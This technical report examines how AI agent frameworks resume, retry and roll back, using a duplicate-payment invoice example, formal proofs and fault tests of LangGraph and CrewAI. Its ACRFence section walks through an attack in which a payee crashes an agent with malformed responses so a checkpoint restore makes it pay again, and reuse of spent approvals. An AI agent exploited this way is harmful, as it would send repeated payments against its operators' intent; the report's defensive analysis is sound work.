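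The argument score is the number of fields that two calls share divided by the number of distinct fields in either call. Two payment requests with the same supplier and amount but different reference numbers score 0.5, because they share two of four distinct fields, with each reference number counted separately. An average of 0.69 therefore doesn't show whether the differences were in the search words or in a field that a bank uses to recognise duplicates. A step scores zero if the two runs used different tools.

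Yagubyan found no significant link between varying arguments and failed tasks, and called the variation benign. This is reasonable for the tasks in the study, where looking up "alice" instead of "Alice" finds the same person. The study didn't test cases that need an exact match, such as a bank comparing reference numbers.

Setting the temperature to zero may not make a whole agent more predictable. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. At temperature zero, one agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. Some of the variation may come from the tools and their timing, since these agents worked in real software environments.

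### Replay, retry and regeneration

Whether any of this can cause a second payment depends on which part of the invoice run the system repeats.

| What happens | Where the model's answer comes from | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded output | The history | Nothing, because the payment's result is also in the history |
| Retry of a recorded request | The history | The same request with the same reference number |
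| Regeneration after a rollback | A new model call | A new request, possibly with a new reference number |

A retry of the model call itself may bring a different answer, but nothing has acted on the lost one. Regeneration is more dangerous. In the invoice workflow, the program sets the payment's idempotency key from the invoice number. Suppose a developer leaves this to the model instead and asks it to write a unique reference for each payment. The run then goes like this:

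1. The model requests a payment of $500 with the reference A17. The bank pays and stores A17.
2. The agent crashes while fetching the receipt, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the model chose to pay.
3. The restored conversation contains no trace of the payment. The model requests it again and writes the reference C42.
4. The bank looks for C42, finds nothing and pays another $500.

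The bank's duplicate check has worked as designed. The two payments have the same amount and supplier, but the bank can't refuse the second on that basis, because a company may owe the same supplier $500 twice.

Regeneration can happen after a crash as well as after an operator chooses a rollback. If a single LangGraph operation or Temporal step both calls the model and makes the payment, restarting it after a crash begins with a new model call.

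### The ACRFence experiment

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. A dishonest payee controls a service that the agent uses to confirm receipts. After the payment goes through, the service sends a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the earlier checkpoint, and the agent pays again with a new reference. The payee can repeat the attack to collect more payments, and each transaction looks legitimate on its own.

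The researchers tested this using Claude Code with its built-in checkpoints, but with Qwen3-32B as the model. They simulated the outside services, including a bank that recognised duplicates by their reference number, and placed the checkpoint between the agent's verification and the irreversible action. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate, compared with none of the ten runs without one. They also found that restoring a checkpoint can bring back a single-use approval that has already been used. The agent can then apply it to a different action if the service checking the approval keeps no record of its use.

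The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but it gives only a rough idea of the rate. A true rate of 75% would still produce ten duplicates in a row about once in 18 attempts. The comparison also provides little evidence about rounding errors, which the paper cites as a reason why restored agents send different requests even at temperature zero. The paper doesn't report the temperature of its own runs, and an agent with no memory of the first payment would probably write a different reference under any settings, because a unique reference is supposed to be new each time.

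For the same reason, the paper's conclusion that agents "inevitably" produce different tool calls after a restore is too strong. Thinking Machines Lab got the same answer all 1,000 times, and many of the repeated calls in Yagubyan's study matched. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a duplicate check fails when it relies on a value that the agent regenerates after each restore.

Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 problem reports from 12 agent frameworks. LangGraph had the most, with eight or more, mainly about tools running again when an agent resumes. Others involved CrewAI sending emails twice and the automation tool n8n repeating charges after a retry. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding can't undo outside effects.

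The reports show that unwanted repetition occurs in many products. They don't show how often, because nobody counted the runs that went well, and popular frameworks attract more reports. They also mix in faults unrelated to a model changing its arguments, such as OpenClaw processing a webhook twice or an undo in Cursor reverting another agent's work. Part of the evidence that three of the frameworks lack protection comes from Schneider's post for Diagrid, which sells a remedy.

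ACRFence is a proposed program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call with its arguments and result. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log, using the fields that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignoring others, such as timestamps and reference numbers. If the new call meant the same as a logged one, the program would return the logged result without running the tool. If it differed, the program would block the call, show the agent the earlier one and require an explicit fork before going ahead. The researchers have neither built nor tested it.

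### What the remedies leave open

Recording the model's outputs solves the problem for crashes, provided the engine stores each answer before the agent acts on it. This works with any model at any temperature. It can't help when an operator rolls back to a point before the answer, because operators usually roll back to get a new one.

A recorded answer also remains usable after the provider retires the model, because a replay doesn't call the model again. But if the history contains an unfinished call to the retired version, every retry will fail. If the developer switches to a newer version, that model will handle the rest of the run and may interpret the earlier conversation differently.

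Making inference deterministic addresses the cause of the variation. *Vosti* (2026), a project to formally verify deterministic inference, lists vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek among the systems that have adopted kernels like those Thinking Machines Lab proposed. These kernels are slower, though the measured slowdown varies with the setup.

| Method | Test | Cost compared with ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|
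| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, unoptimised | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 55 seconds instead of 26 |
| The same with a better attention kernel | As above | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, measured by Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, eight workloads | 24–36% lower throughput |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, measured by Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B, batches of four | More than double the latency |
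| BlockLock's fixed-width rows in vLLM | As above | 5.4–6.9% higher latency |

The slowdown can be far larger for single operations. *CoRun* (2026) reports matrix multiplication running up to 36.2 times slower. It instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so the ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order.

On a shared server, one request that needs a reproducible answer can also slow down all the others. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed determinism, SGLang ran the whole batch through slower kernels and throughput fell to about 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels, recomputes it in fixed-size groups and redoes everything after the first mismatch. It checks only the requests that need determinism, and its throughput in the same test was 911. BlockLock also keeps the fast kernels, but gives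 a request that needs determinism the same dimensions in every batch.

Most of these guarantees hold only on the same hardware. Qi and colleagues promise identical results only for a fixed combination of chip, software and settings, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that another chip or software version may give different values. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims for identical results on different chips by restricting the arithmetic to operations that follow a common standard. Higher numerical precision also helps. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 results were nearly reproducible across two chip types, but FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the test problems diverged.

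Even perfect determinism would do little for the invoice run. It guarantees the same answer only to the same prompt, and after a rollback the prompt often contains something new, such as an error message or the operator's correction. If the prompt hasn't changed, a model that misread $50 as $500 will misread it again. A reference number from a random generator outside the model will still change. A company that rents a model over the internet also can't choose the kernels or keep a retired version running. Deterministic inference is more useful for testing and debugging, where a developer wants to reproduce a failure on the same machine.

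Deriving the key from the intent, as the invoice workflow does with the invoice number, takes less work and protects the payment more directly. It works even if the model changes, as long as the key doesn't depend on text the model writes. If a developer calculates the key from the supplier's name as the model writes it, "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" will produce different keys.

Someone still has to decide what counts as the same intent. Suppose the company gets the mistaken $500 back and wants to pay the correct $50. If the key is only the invoice number, the bank may treat the correction as a repeat and return the old payment's result. A person could solve this by adding a revision number to the key. Other actions have no obvious key, since an agent may have good reason to email the same supplier twice in a day.

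Comparing new calls with logged ones, as ACRFence proposes, could cover such cases without a key and would tolerate a newer model's different wording, but the protection would then depend on another model's judgement. If that model confuses two real invoices for $500 from the same supplier, the second never gets paid, although the agent receives a result showing that it was. An attacker may also find wording that makes a repeat look new. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge both misclassification and deliberate evasion as open problems. If a crash occurs after the payment but before its result is recorded, the log, like a replay engine's history, also has no completed payment to compare against.

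## What has been proved about resuming and rolling back

Designers of distributed systems faced the gap between making a payment and recording it long before AI agents existed, and they found a rule that partly closes it. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the message, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem, and it arises because some outputs can't be undone, such as a character a printer has printed or notes a cash machine has handed out.

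In the invoice run, the output is the $500 payment, and the state behind it includes the model's decision to pay. The program therefore has to store the model's answer before it sends the payment, because a new model call after a crash might return a different amount. Temporal does this, but LangGraph's `async` mode can start the payment while it is still saving the checkpoint that contains the decision.

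A deliberate rollback can break the same consistency. If the sender of a message returns to a point before sending it, the receiver has to return to a point before receiving it. Otherwise the combined state contains a message that was received but never sent. If the invoice agent reports each payment to a bookkeeping agent, an operator who rolls back the invoice agent may also have to roll back the bookkeeping agent, and then any agent it has written to. Elnozahy and colleagues describe how this can continue until every process is back at its starting point, which they call the domino effect. A bank won't roll back its records to match, so rolling back past a payment leaves the agent's state inconsistent with the bank's.

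The recovered state must be one that a correct run could have reached, given everything already visible outside the system, but it need not have actually occurred. A rollback can therefore leave a mixture of old and new components, as long as the mixture doesn't contradict outside records, such as a bank's.

### Paying and recording

Storing the decision first doesn't tell a restarted agent whether the payment went through. Suppose the bank ignores idempotency keys and can't answer questions about past payments. The survey models the outside world in much the same way, as a process that keeps no state and takes no part in recovery. Each simple order of operations then fails in one of two crashes:

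| Order in the program | Crash before the request reaches the bank | Crash after the bank has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record | The agent finds no record and pays, which is correct | The agent finds no record and pays again |
| Record, then pay | The agent finds a record and never pays | The agent finds a record and moves on, which is correct |

Recording the start, paying and then recording the result doesn't help either. A short argument covers every such scheme:

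1. Take two runs with identical records up to the moment of payment. One crashes just before the request leaves the machine. The other crashes just after the bank has paid, before the program stores anything more.
2. The restarted program finds the same records in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently.
3. If it sends the request, the late crash leads to two payments. If it doesn't, the early crash leads to none.
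4. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the program sends the request with probability q, it is wrong with probability q after the late crash and 1 − q after the early one. At least one of these is 50% or more.

Keeping extra records on the agent's side does not help, because a crash can always happen between the last write before the payment and the first write after it.

If the bank stores idempotency keys, resending the request is correct after either crash. If the bank can answer "Have you paid invoice 1047?", the program can tell the two cases apart. Asking is less reliable than using keys, because the original request may still be in transit when the bank answers no. The program then sends another request, and both arrive.

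### What the proofs about Durable Functions cover

A replay engine can still guarantee a good deal about its own records. Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021), in *Durable Functions*, studied Microsoft's engine through three mathematical models, each closer to the real system than the last:

- The high-level model has no failures and processes everything exactly once.
- The compute-storage model separates a durable store from workers that may fail at any time or do the same work twice.
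- The replay model adds the recorded history and rebuilds a workflow by running its code again.

A formal proof shows that anything an observer can see in the compute-storage model could also happen in the high-level one. A worker may repeat work, but the application's state looks as if the work happened once. The proof requires the store to save all of a worker's progress, including updated state and message queues, in one atomic commit.

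For example, suppose a function counts the messages in a queue by reading a number, adding one and writing it back for each message. If a worker crashes after the write but before the queue marks the message as done, another worker counts the message again. If one commit both saves the new number and removes the message, a crash leaves either both changes or neither.

The replay model and the compute-storage model have been proved bisimilar, meaning that each can match the other's visible behaviour step by step. This result requires the workflow to be deterministic but not its activities, so it also holds for agents that call a model inside an activity.

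The guarantee protects the application's internal state (its stored objects, its queues and the progress of its workflows) against temporary infrastructure faults, but it doesn't stop an activity from paying an invoice twice.

The proofs are about idealised models, which Burckhardt and colleagues built from Microsoft's documentation, the open-source code and discussions with the development team. That work exposed behaviour that nobody had fully specified and influenced the design of two new storage backends, but it didn't verify the code that customers run.

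### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan proposes a definition of correct behaviour, called the resume contract, for agent frameworks that save checkpoints. In Khan's model, a run carries out steps in a fixed order, and each step has one outside effect that must not happen twice. One step waits for a person's answer. Completing a step adds a record to a durable log, and a crash erases everything held only in memory.

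| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A recovered run continues from the last recorded state, or from the same state rebuilt from the log | After a crash, the agent still has the $500 it read from the invoice |
| Effect exactly-once | Each effect happens at most once on a branch, whatever interruptions occur | The supplier receives one payment although the agent crashes twice |
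| Fork determinism | Each requested fork follows the answer given for that fork | An operator opens a second branch with the answer "no", and that branch doesn't pay |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects a record that doesn't fit the required format | An invoice record without an amount causes an error and isn't saved |
| Consume-once | One approval permits one resume, and repeated delivery has no effect | The manager's browser sends "yes" twice, and the agent pays once |
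| Recovery determinism | Identical logs lead to identical decisions about what to skip and what to run | Two restarts from copies of the same log both skip the payment |

Replaying the workflow from the start satisfies prefix continuation if the replay takes the results of completed steps from the log, but rebuilding the state from the original input and repeating the steps' effects does not satisfy it.

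Effect exactly-once applies to each branch separately, because anyone who requests a fork also requests the effects that follow from it. If a company wants only one payment across all branches, it needs an idempotency key at the bank.

Consume-once requires more than preventing a second payment. Suppose two processes resume with the same approval, and the second receives the stored result of the first payment. The bank has paid only once, but the approval record is wrong because two resumes have used an approval that permitted one.

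A framework that refuses every resume would satisfy all six properties. Khan therefore adds a requirement that runs eventually complete.

### Why a repeated message needs a mark of intent

Fork determinism and consume-once can require opposite handling of the same message. Suppose the manager approved the $500 payment, the agent paid, and the framework now receives another "yes" for the same approval. The second "yes" may be an accidental duplicate, or an operator may want a second branch with the same answer, perhaps because the company owes the supplier another identical instalment.

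Khan proves that no system can handle both cases correctly if the message carries no mark that distinguishes them:

1. Start from a state in which the run has used the approval and paid once.
2. Imagine two situations with the same stored data, the same earlier messages and the same time on every clock. In each, the same "yes" arrives for the same approval.
3. In the duplicate situation, the network has delivered an old message again. Consume-once requires that nothing further happens.
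4. In the fork situation, the operator wants a new branch. Fork determinism, together with effect exactly-once on each branch, requires a new branch with one new payment.
5. A deterministic system receives identical information in both situations, so it does the same thing. If it opens a branch and pays, it mishandles the duplicate. Otherwise, it mishandles the fork.
6. Suppose instead that the system chooses at random and opens the branch with probability q. It handles the fork correctly with probability at most q and the duplicate with probability at most 1 − q. The two success rates add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation it fails half the time or more.

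This argument works like the one about the two crashes, except that the missing information is what the sender wanted rather than whether the bank had paid.

The proof still applies to a framework that treats every changed answer as a request for a fork, because the proof uses two identical answers. Such a framework would also create an unwanted fork when a manager clicks "no" after "yes" to correct a mistake.

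The lemma doesn't apply if a visible mark distinguishes a duplicate from a fork, such as a fork flag or a request ID that stays the same on retries and changes for a new fork. An ID for the approval alone isn't enough, since a duplicate and a fork both refer to the same approval. DBOS has a separate command for starting a fork, which makes the intent explicit. The lemma also doesn't apply if the environment rules out duplicates or forbids forks with the same answer.

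Khan's model of LangGraph shows what can happen without a clear mark. The framework reuses the first answer recorded at a checkpoint, so repeating a "yes" is harmless, but a fork that supplies "no" also receives "yes". In the model, storing each answer under both the checkpoint and a resume number fixes the fork and keeps retries harmless. The lemma doesn't fully explain LangGraph's behaviour, though, because LangGraph's documentation describes addressing an earlier checkpoint as a way both to fork and to replay. Under one of those readings, the address could serve as the mark.

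### What a computer checked

Khan wrote the contract in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. A program called TLC then visited every state the model could reach. The smallest version had three steps, two possible answers and, in most runs, one crash. It had 59 distinct states, and all six properties held in each. A larger version had ten steps, four possible answers, up to five resumes and four crashes. It had about 7.4 million states, and again no property was violated.

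Khan also built six faults into the model, one at a time, to see which properties each would break. Restarting from the first step broke effect exactly-once, prefix continuation and consume-once. Ignoring a fork's new answer broke only fork determinism. Most of these faults came from behaviour observed in real frameworks, so the results show the contract can detect such faults.

How much the model does in a single move limits what the check covers. In one published trace, a single move both carries out a step's effect and saves its record, so the model can't include a crash between the bank's payment and the agent's record of it. The properties hold in the model partly because it omits this case, which no framework can solve alone. Khan relies on idempotency keys to handle lost confirmations.

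The original model also treated using an approval as one indivisible step, so two processes in the model could never use the same approval at once. In Khan's tests, real LangGraph processes did so. A companion model splits the step into reading the approval and marking it as used. Two processes can then both read the approval as unused before either marks it, and the agent may pay twice.

Another companion model covers a crash while the agent is waiting for the manager. All six properties hold whether the pending request is in durable storage or only in memory, but the run is guaranteed to finish eventually only if the request is in durable storage.

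An exhaustive search covers only the sizes it explores, so Khan also wrote a proof that the correct reference model has the six properties at every size the proof's assumptions allow. TLAPS, a program that checks mathematical proofs about TLA+ models, checked each of the 196 smaller claims that make up the proof. Khan has no unbounded proof that the lists of properties broken by each fault are complete.

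For software, the proofs cover much less. Khan's tool REMIT adds the contract's checks to existing frameworks. The verifier Verus checked the function that decides what to skip after a crash, and an automated test keeps the verified source identical to the published source. Khan doesn't claim to have verified the whole package or its compiled form.

A verifier can accept a proof that establishes nothing, as happened with an earlier version of the REMIT proofs. Khan had defined fork determinism and recovery determinism in a way that made both true by definition. Khan deleted those proofs and wrote new ones, each with a deliberately faulty version that the verifier must reject.

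Khan also doesn't claim that the six properties are a complete or minimal set, that the results show how common any fault is, or that the tested frameworks represent the whole field. The August 2026 paper offers reviewers access to its models and proof files on request, but the files weren't yet public. Until they are, most readers have to rely on Khan's account of the checks.

### Deciding whether a particular rollback is safe

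A framework can satisfy the resume contract and still let an operator request a harmful rollback. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that checks a proposed change before it takes effect. In the paper, "restore" means returning to a checkpoint, and "merge" means combining branches or selecting one.

In the main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, then gets the school's approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent could ask for approval again or pay L as well.

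The checker therefore relies on a record that the agent can't change. The record has to contain four kinds of information:

- The task's structure and required results, such as a purchase from L or from R.
- Which calls refer to the same action, so that a restored request to "approve purchase 42" doesn't become a second approval.
- Earlier authorisations and the progress of each call, including the authorised payment to R.
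- Which rules apply to a call that overlaps with the change, for example a payment request that arrives during the restore.

Zheng and colleagues prove that no checker can always give the right answer if it lacks any one of these four parts. For each part, they construct two records that look identical without that part but require different answers. Even a complete list of calls and authorisations is not enough if nothing links each authorisation to its action.

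When the agent requests a change, the checker works as follows:

1. It builds the changed workflow from the record and determines which results the task still requires. A result stops being required only if it is finished or if the party that required it has signed its removal.
2. It lists every order of calls that would complete each result. It marks each call as needing a new authorisation or reusing an earlier one.
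3. It removes every order that breaks the policy, such as paying both suppliers.
4. It removes every order that passes through a point where some result is still possible under the workflow but has no permitted way to finish.
5. It repeats step 4 until nothing more changes, because each removal may leave another result without a way to finish.

In symbols, let B₀ contain every pair (r, y) in which y is a permitted order that completes result r. A pair in B₀ also belongs to Bᵢ₊₁ if it passes this test for every beginning z of y, including the empty one:

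for every result r′ that is still possible after z, Bᵢ contains a pair (r′, y′) in which y′ begins with z.

The checker returns one of three answers. "Accepted" comes with the largest set of orders the runtime can safely allow. "Reject" comes with a list of the removed orders and the reason for each removal, which another program can verify. "Invalid" means the request doesn't fit the record, for instance because the checkpoint doesn't exist.

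There is a single largest safe set because combining two safe sets gives another safe set. Every result that had a way to finish in either set still has one in the combined set.

Before an accepted change takes effect, the runtime rechecks the record and installs the new rules in one transaction. If a tool call has gone through in the meantime, the checker has to discard its answer and start over.

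For the invoice agent, this would stop a restored payment request from causing a second payment, even if the model wrote a new reference number. The runtime first converts each request into a standard form and looks for an existing action with that form. This works only if whoever registers the payment tool defines a standard form that ignores reference numbers.

### Two safe plans that conflict

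The checker can reject a combination of plans even when each plan is safe alone. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a software release with a normal and an emergency plan. The normal plan requires approval and then deployment, while the emergency plan allows immediate deployment, followed by a report.

The combined workflow contains one deployment call, which both plans share, and a choice between approval and the report. It doesn't specify whether deployment comes before or after the other call. The policy permits only two complete orders: approval then deployment, and deployment then report.

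| Round | Order examined | What the checker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval, deployment | Both plans can finish from the start, and only the normal plan remains possible after approval | Keep |
| 1 | Deployment, report | After deployment, the workflow still allows the normal plan, but policy forbids approval after deployment | Remove |
| 2 | Approval, deployment | At the start, the emergency plan no longer has any way to finish | Remove |

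The checker rejects the combination because no workable option remains. If the runtime allows deployment before approval, the normal plan can't finish. If it blocks deployment until approval, the emergency plan is impossible. The checker can't drop either plan because the task requires both to be available.

The rejection depends on how the company describes the task. If it instead registered two separate branches, "approve, then deploy" and "deploy, then report", each with its own deployment call, the checker would accept this version under the same policy, by the paper's rules. Every call has to name its place in the workflow, so an agent that deploys first has already chosen the emergency branch. That call rules out the normal plan, and nothing is stranded.

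A rejection may therefore mean only that the registered workflow leaves a choice open for too long, not that the intended work is unsafe.

### Whether open-ended agents meet the assumptions

Zheng and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a finite core of the checker and the rules for all six forms of fork, restore and merge. Some of the more general results have only written proofs. All the guarantees require that every tool call is visible to the runtime and that the company has registered the task's structure beforehand.

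The runtime can track every call if an agent has only a few narrow tools, such as "request approval" and "pay invoice", and no other network access. A coding agent with a terminal is harder to control. If a payment password is on the machine, one command can contact the bank without using the payment tool. Sending every terminal command through the runtime doesn't fully solve this, because a single command can run a script that takes any number of actions. The company also has to remove the password and block the script's direct access to outside services.

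Registering the task is easy for the five-step invoice run. For an agent told to "find out why sales fell and fix it", nobody can list the useful calls in advance, since each depends on what the agent has just found. A very permissive description would be too large to check, because the checker has to write out every permitted sequence, and ten tools allow 10⁵⁰ sequences of 50 calls.

Even much smaller tasks can be slow to check if their calls have no fixed order. Six calls have 720 possible orders, and in the paper's measurements the checker took up to about 50 milliseconds to list them. Ten calls have more than 3.6 million, which would take about four minutes to list if the time grows in proportion.

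The system lets an agent request an extension to its task that adds new calls and rules, but the party responsible for the policy must have signed the extension. The agent could work in stages, with someone approving an extension whenever the existing workflow no longer covers what the agent needs. The paper proves that safety holds after any finite number of extensions. It doesn't measure how often an open-ended agent would need one or how long people would take to approve it.

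A more practical design would register only consequential actions. The agent could read and search freely in an isolated environment, while approvals, payments and deployments went through the trusted runtime. This would suit the invoice agent, which may take any number of steps to investigate an unclear invoice but always follows the same pattern when it pays one.

This design still requires the bank to cooperate. In the paper's model, a call counts as processed once the runtime has authorised it, even if the outside service hasn't acted yet. To establish whether the payment happened, Zheng and colleagues assume that the service recognises repeated requests or can report what it has done, and that it supplies signed records of completed actions.

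## Fault tests of agent frameworks

The proofs about resuming and rolling back cover mathematical models of software, but two studies from August 2026 tested the software itself. Khan ran short scripted programs on five agent frameworks and checked their behaviour against the six properties of the resume contract. Wu and colleagues had a language model carry out benchmark tasks on five agent systems, then restored a checkpoint from each run. Both studies include LangGraph and CrewAI.

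### Scripted faults in five frameworks

Most of Khan's 47 numbered tests, including all those used in the comparison below, contain no model calls. Simple Python functions stand in for the agent's steps, so the same test on the same package versions should always give the same result. A typical test performs an effect that must not happen twice, pauses for a person's decision, or stops after the framework has saved a step's result. Some tests stop with an error inside the program. In others, Khan kills the whole process at a fixed point so that timing doesn't affect the outcome.

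The tests count effects in a record outside the framework. Checking only the saved state could have missed duplicates, because in both CrewAI and LangGraph it could look correct after an effect had happened twice.

Khan counts a failure only if a framework contradicts its own documentation or saves corrupt data without an error. The table includes any warning in the documentation that work may run again. A dash means Khan didn't test the property.

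| Framework and method | Prefix continuation | Effect exactly-once | Fork determinism | Checkpoint validity | Consume-once | Recovery determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Holds | Holds after a pause, fails after a crash | Fails | Fails | Holds for one resume at a time, fails for several at once | Holds |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, separate steps for question and answer | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | – |
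| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting inside a step | Repeats work, as documented | Repeats work, as documented | Holds | Holds | Holds | – |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoints | Fails | Fails | – | – | – | – |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, `@persist` | Repeats work, no documented rule | Repeats work, no documented rule | – | – | – | – |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Holds | Holds | – | Holds | Holds | – |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | – | Holds | – | Holds | Holds | – |

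Some of these results are weaker than they look. If a process dies inside a pydantic-graph step, no effect happens twice, but only because the framework's resume function rejects the file the framework saved and the run never continues. A process that dies between two steps resumes normally, but an agent spends most of its time inside steps. AutoGen leaves the developer to store its state, so its result for checkpoint validity means only that it rejects altered state when loading it. The consume-once results for frameworks other than LangGraph come from tests that ran one resume at a time.

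The two LlamaIndex rows show that the result depends on how the developer writes the agent. If one step asks the manager and another handles the answer, nothing runs twice. If a single step asks and then waits, the code before the wait runs again after a restore. An agent that paid one invoice and then asked about the next in the same step would pay the first one again. The documentation tells developers to make the code before the wait safe to repeat.

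### LangGraph after a pause and after a crash

The invoice agent is safest on LangGraph while it waits for the manager's approval. Khan killed the process during this wait and resumed the run in a new process. LangGraph kept the pending request, didn't repeat the earlier work, and carried out the approved action once.

By contrast, a crash while the agent is working can cause finished tasks to run again. In one test, Khan killed the process after a task had finished and LangGraph had stored its result in the database. The new process ran the task again, so its effect happened twice. In another test, a workflow with two tasks made five writes to its checkpoint store, and Khan killed it after each write in turn. Finished work ran again in all four cases where the workflow had not yet completed.

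LangGraph reuses the stored results of finished tasks when it resumes from a pause, but it didn't reuse them after these crashes. A Temporal replay reuses stored results from the history after either a pause or a crash. On LangGraph, the risk of a second payment therefore appears to last until the next full checkpoint is saved, even if the bank's confirmation has already been stored.

The crash behaviour is more certain than the claim that it contradicts the documentation. LangChain states that if one node fails, LangGraph keeps the results of other nodes that succeeded in the same superstep and doesn't run them again on resume. Khan applies this statement to crashes, but it describes a failed node, not a dead process. LangGraph did behave as documented when Khan tested an error in one of two parallel branches and retried in the same process. Khan accepts that a clarification from the maintainers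 could turn the crash result into a documented limitation, though the supplier would still receive two payments.

The tests also reproduced the fork fault in Khan's model of LangGraph. When an approval had already received a "yes", sending it a "no" still produced the "yes" outcome, because LangGraph stored the second answer but never read it. Khan found this in all five tested releases, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. In a run with a real language model, the tool ran a second time with the value from the first decision. An operator who returned to the approval to change $500 to $50 could therefore send another $500.

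A user on LangChain's forum wanted to do the same thing in the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Part of the advice in the thread, *How to time travel to before interrupt*, was to address the new answer to the interrupt's ID. Khan tried this in the Python version, and LangGraph still used the old answer.

In the last LangGraph failure, one step added an empty value to a list that Khan's workflow required to contain only text items. LangGraph saved the list without an error. When another step followed, an error appeared only after LangGraph had stored the bad record. From then on, the functions for reading the run's state failed too.

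### How CrewAI repeats finished work

CrewAI promises in its documentation that a restored run continues "without re-running completed work". Khan tested this with a flow, CrewAI's name for a workflow of connected methods. The first method adds 1 to a total and the second adds 10, so a correct run ends at 11. The second method fails on its first attempt, after CrewAI has saved the first method's work.

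| Way of restoring | Total at the start of the resumed run | What runs again | Final total | Times the first method's effect happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `@persist` | 1 | Both methods | 12 | 2 |
| Checkpoint | 0 | Both methods | 11 | 2 |

The wrong total at least reveals the repetition with `@persist`, but with a checkpoint CrewAI rebuilds the total from its initial value, so the flow ends with the right number. If the first method pays a supplier, the supplier is paid twice while the flow's state looks correct, and the second payment shows up only on the bank statement.

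Khan found the same checkpoint behaviour in every tested release from April to July 2026 that had the restore function. Killing the process instead of raising an error made no difference. But the tests didn't cover crews, which are groups of agents with assigned roles. CrewAI's strongest claim about skipping finished tasks is about crews, and testing it would require real models.

Khan also withdrew one finding about CrewAI. In an early test, a documented setting seemed to save no checkpoints, but it did save them once Khan pinned the versions of all CrewAI's dependencies. Such a result applies to an exact set of package versions.

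### One approval, several payments

A message queue may deliver a manager's approval of a payment twice, and two workers may each pick up a copy. LangGraph ignores the duplicate if the second worker starts after the run has finished, but if both start at about the same time, both make the payment. Khan had two processes resume one pending approval at the same time, and the approved action happened twice in all ten repetitions. The result was the same with checkpoints in SQLite or PostgreSQL, and with the processes on one machine or two.

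Khan then used 2 to 16 processes and spread their starts over up to 25 milliseconds. The 400 runs should have produced 400 effects but produced 2,628. When 16 processes started together, one approval led to 16 effects in every run.

The cause is the one in Khan's companion model: several processes read the approval as unused before any of them marks it as used. LangGraph makes the use of the approval permanent only when the superstep ends, after the approved step has run. Any process that reads the checkpoint before then also pays, so a slower step gives duplicates more time to arrive. Khan measured this with four processes and an artificial delay in the approved step. Multiplying the published proportions by four gives the average number of effects from one approval:

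| Duration of the approved step | All start together | Starts spread over 0.5 seconds | Over 1 second | Over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

If the approved step includes a model call that takes 30 seconds, a duplicate arriving 20 seconds late can still cause a second payment. LangGraph's saved state shows only one branch afterwards. An idempotency key made from the invoice number would prevent the second payment, but it wouldn't correct the approval record.

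### The repair

Khan's repair tool, REMIT, sits between LangGraph and its checkpoint store. In the first design, each process claimed the approval when LangGraph wrote the answer to the store. LangGraph writes the answer in the background while the step is already running, so REMIT rejected the second process only after that process had carried out the effect.

The second design makes the claim earlier, when the process reads the checkpoint. Each process tries to insert the same row into a database table that accepts it only once. The process that succeeds continues, and the other gets an error before it runs anything. With this design, the effect happened once in each of ten repetitions on each database, and once in each of ten more with the processes on separate machines.

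Khan found that, with this protection, viewing a waiting run could use up its approval, because LangGraph uses the same read operation for a process about to resume and for a dashboard that only displays the run. Programs that only inspect a run now have to identify themselves, and the protection is off by default. The published tests don't include a process that crashes after winning the claim but before paying, so they don't show whether the claim also blocks a legitimate retry.

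REMIT fixes the wrong answer on forks by hiding the old answer when a process explicitly opens an earlier checkpoint. It can also reject invalid records before LangGraph saves them. In tests without model calls, the basic tool added less than 5% to the running time. REMIT's first version works only with LangGraph, and Khan doesn't list repeated work after a crash among the repaired faults.

### Outside confirmation

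Khan, the paper's only author, had not made the test code or the proof files public as of the August 2026 version. Earlier public bug reports from other developers support some of the results, namely LangGraph's wrong answer on forks, its invalid records and CrewAI's repeated work. Khan found no earlier report of LangGraph repeating stored work after a crash, so this result most needs an independent test.

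Khan ran the tests on a second computer and got the same results. Khan also made eight deliberate changes to the parts of LangGraph blamed for the faults, and the tests detected all eight. Khan discloses that a results file from the second environment was mistakenly a copy of the first with the computer's name changed. The audit now looks for identical timestamps in results from different computers.

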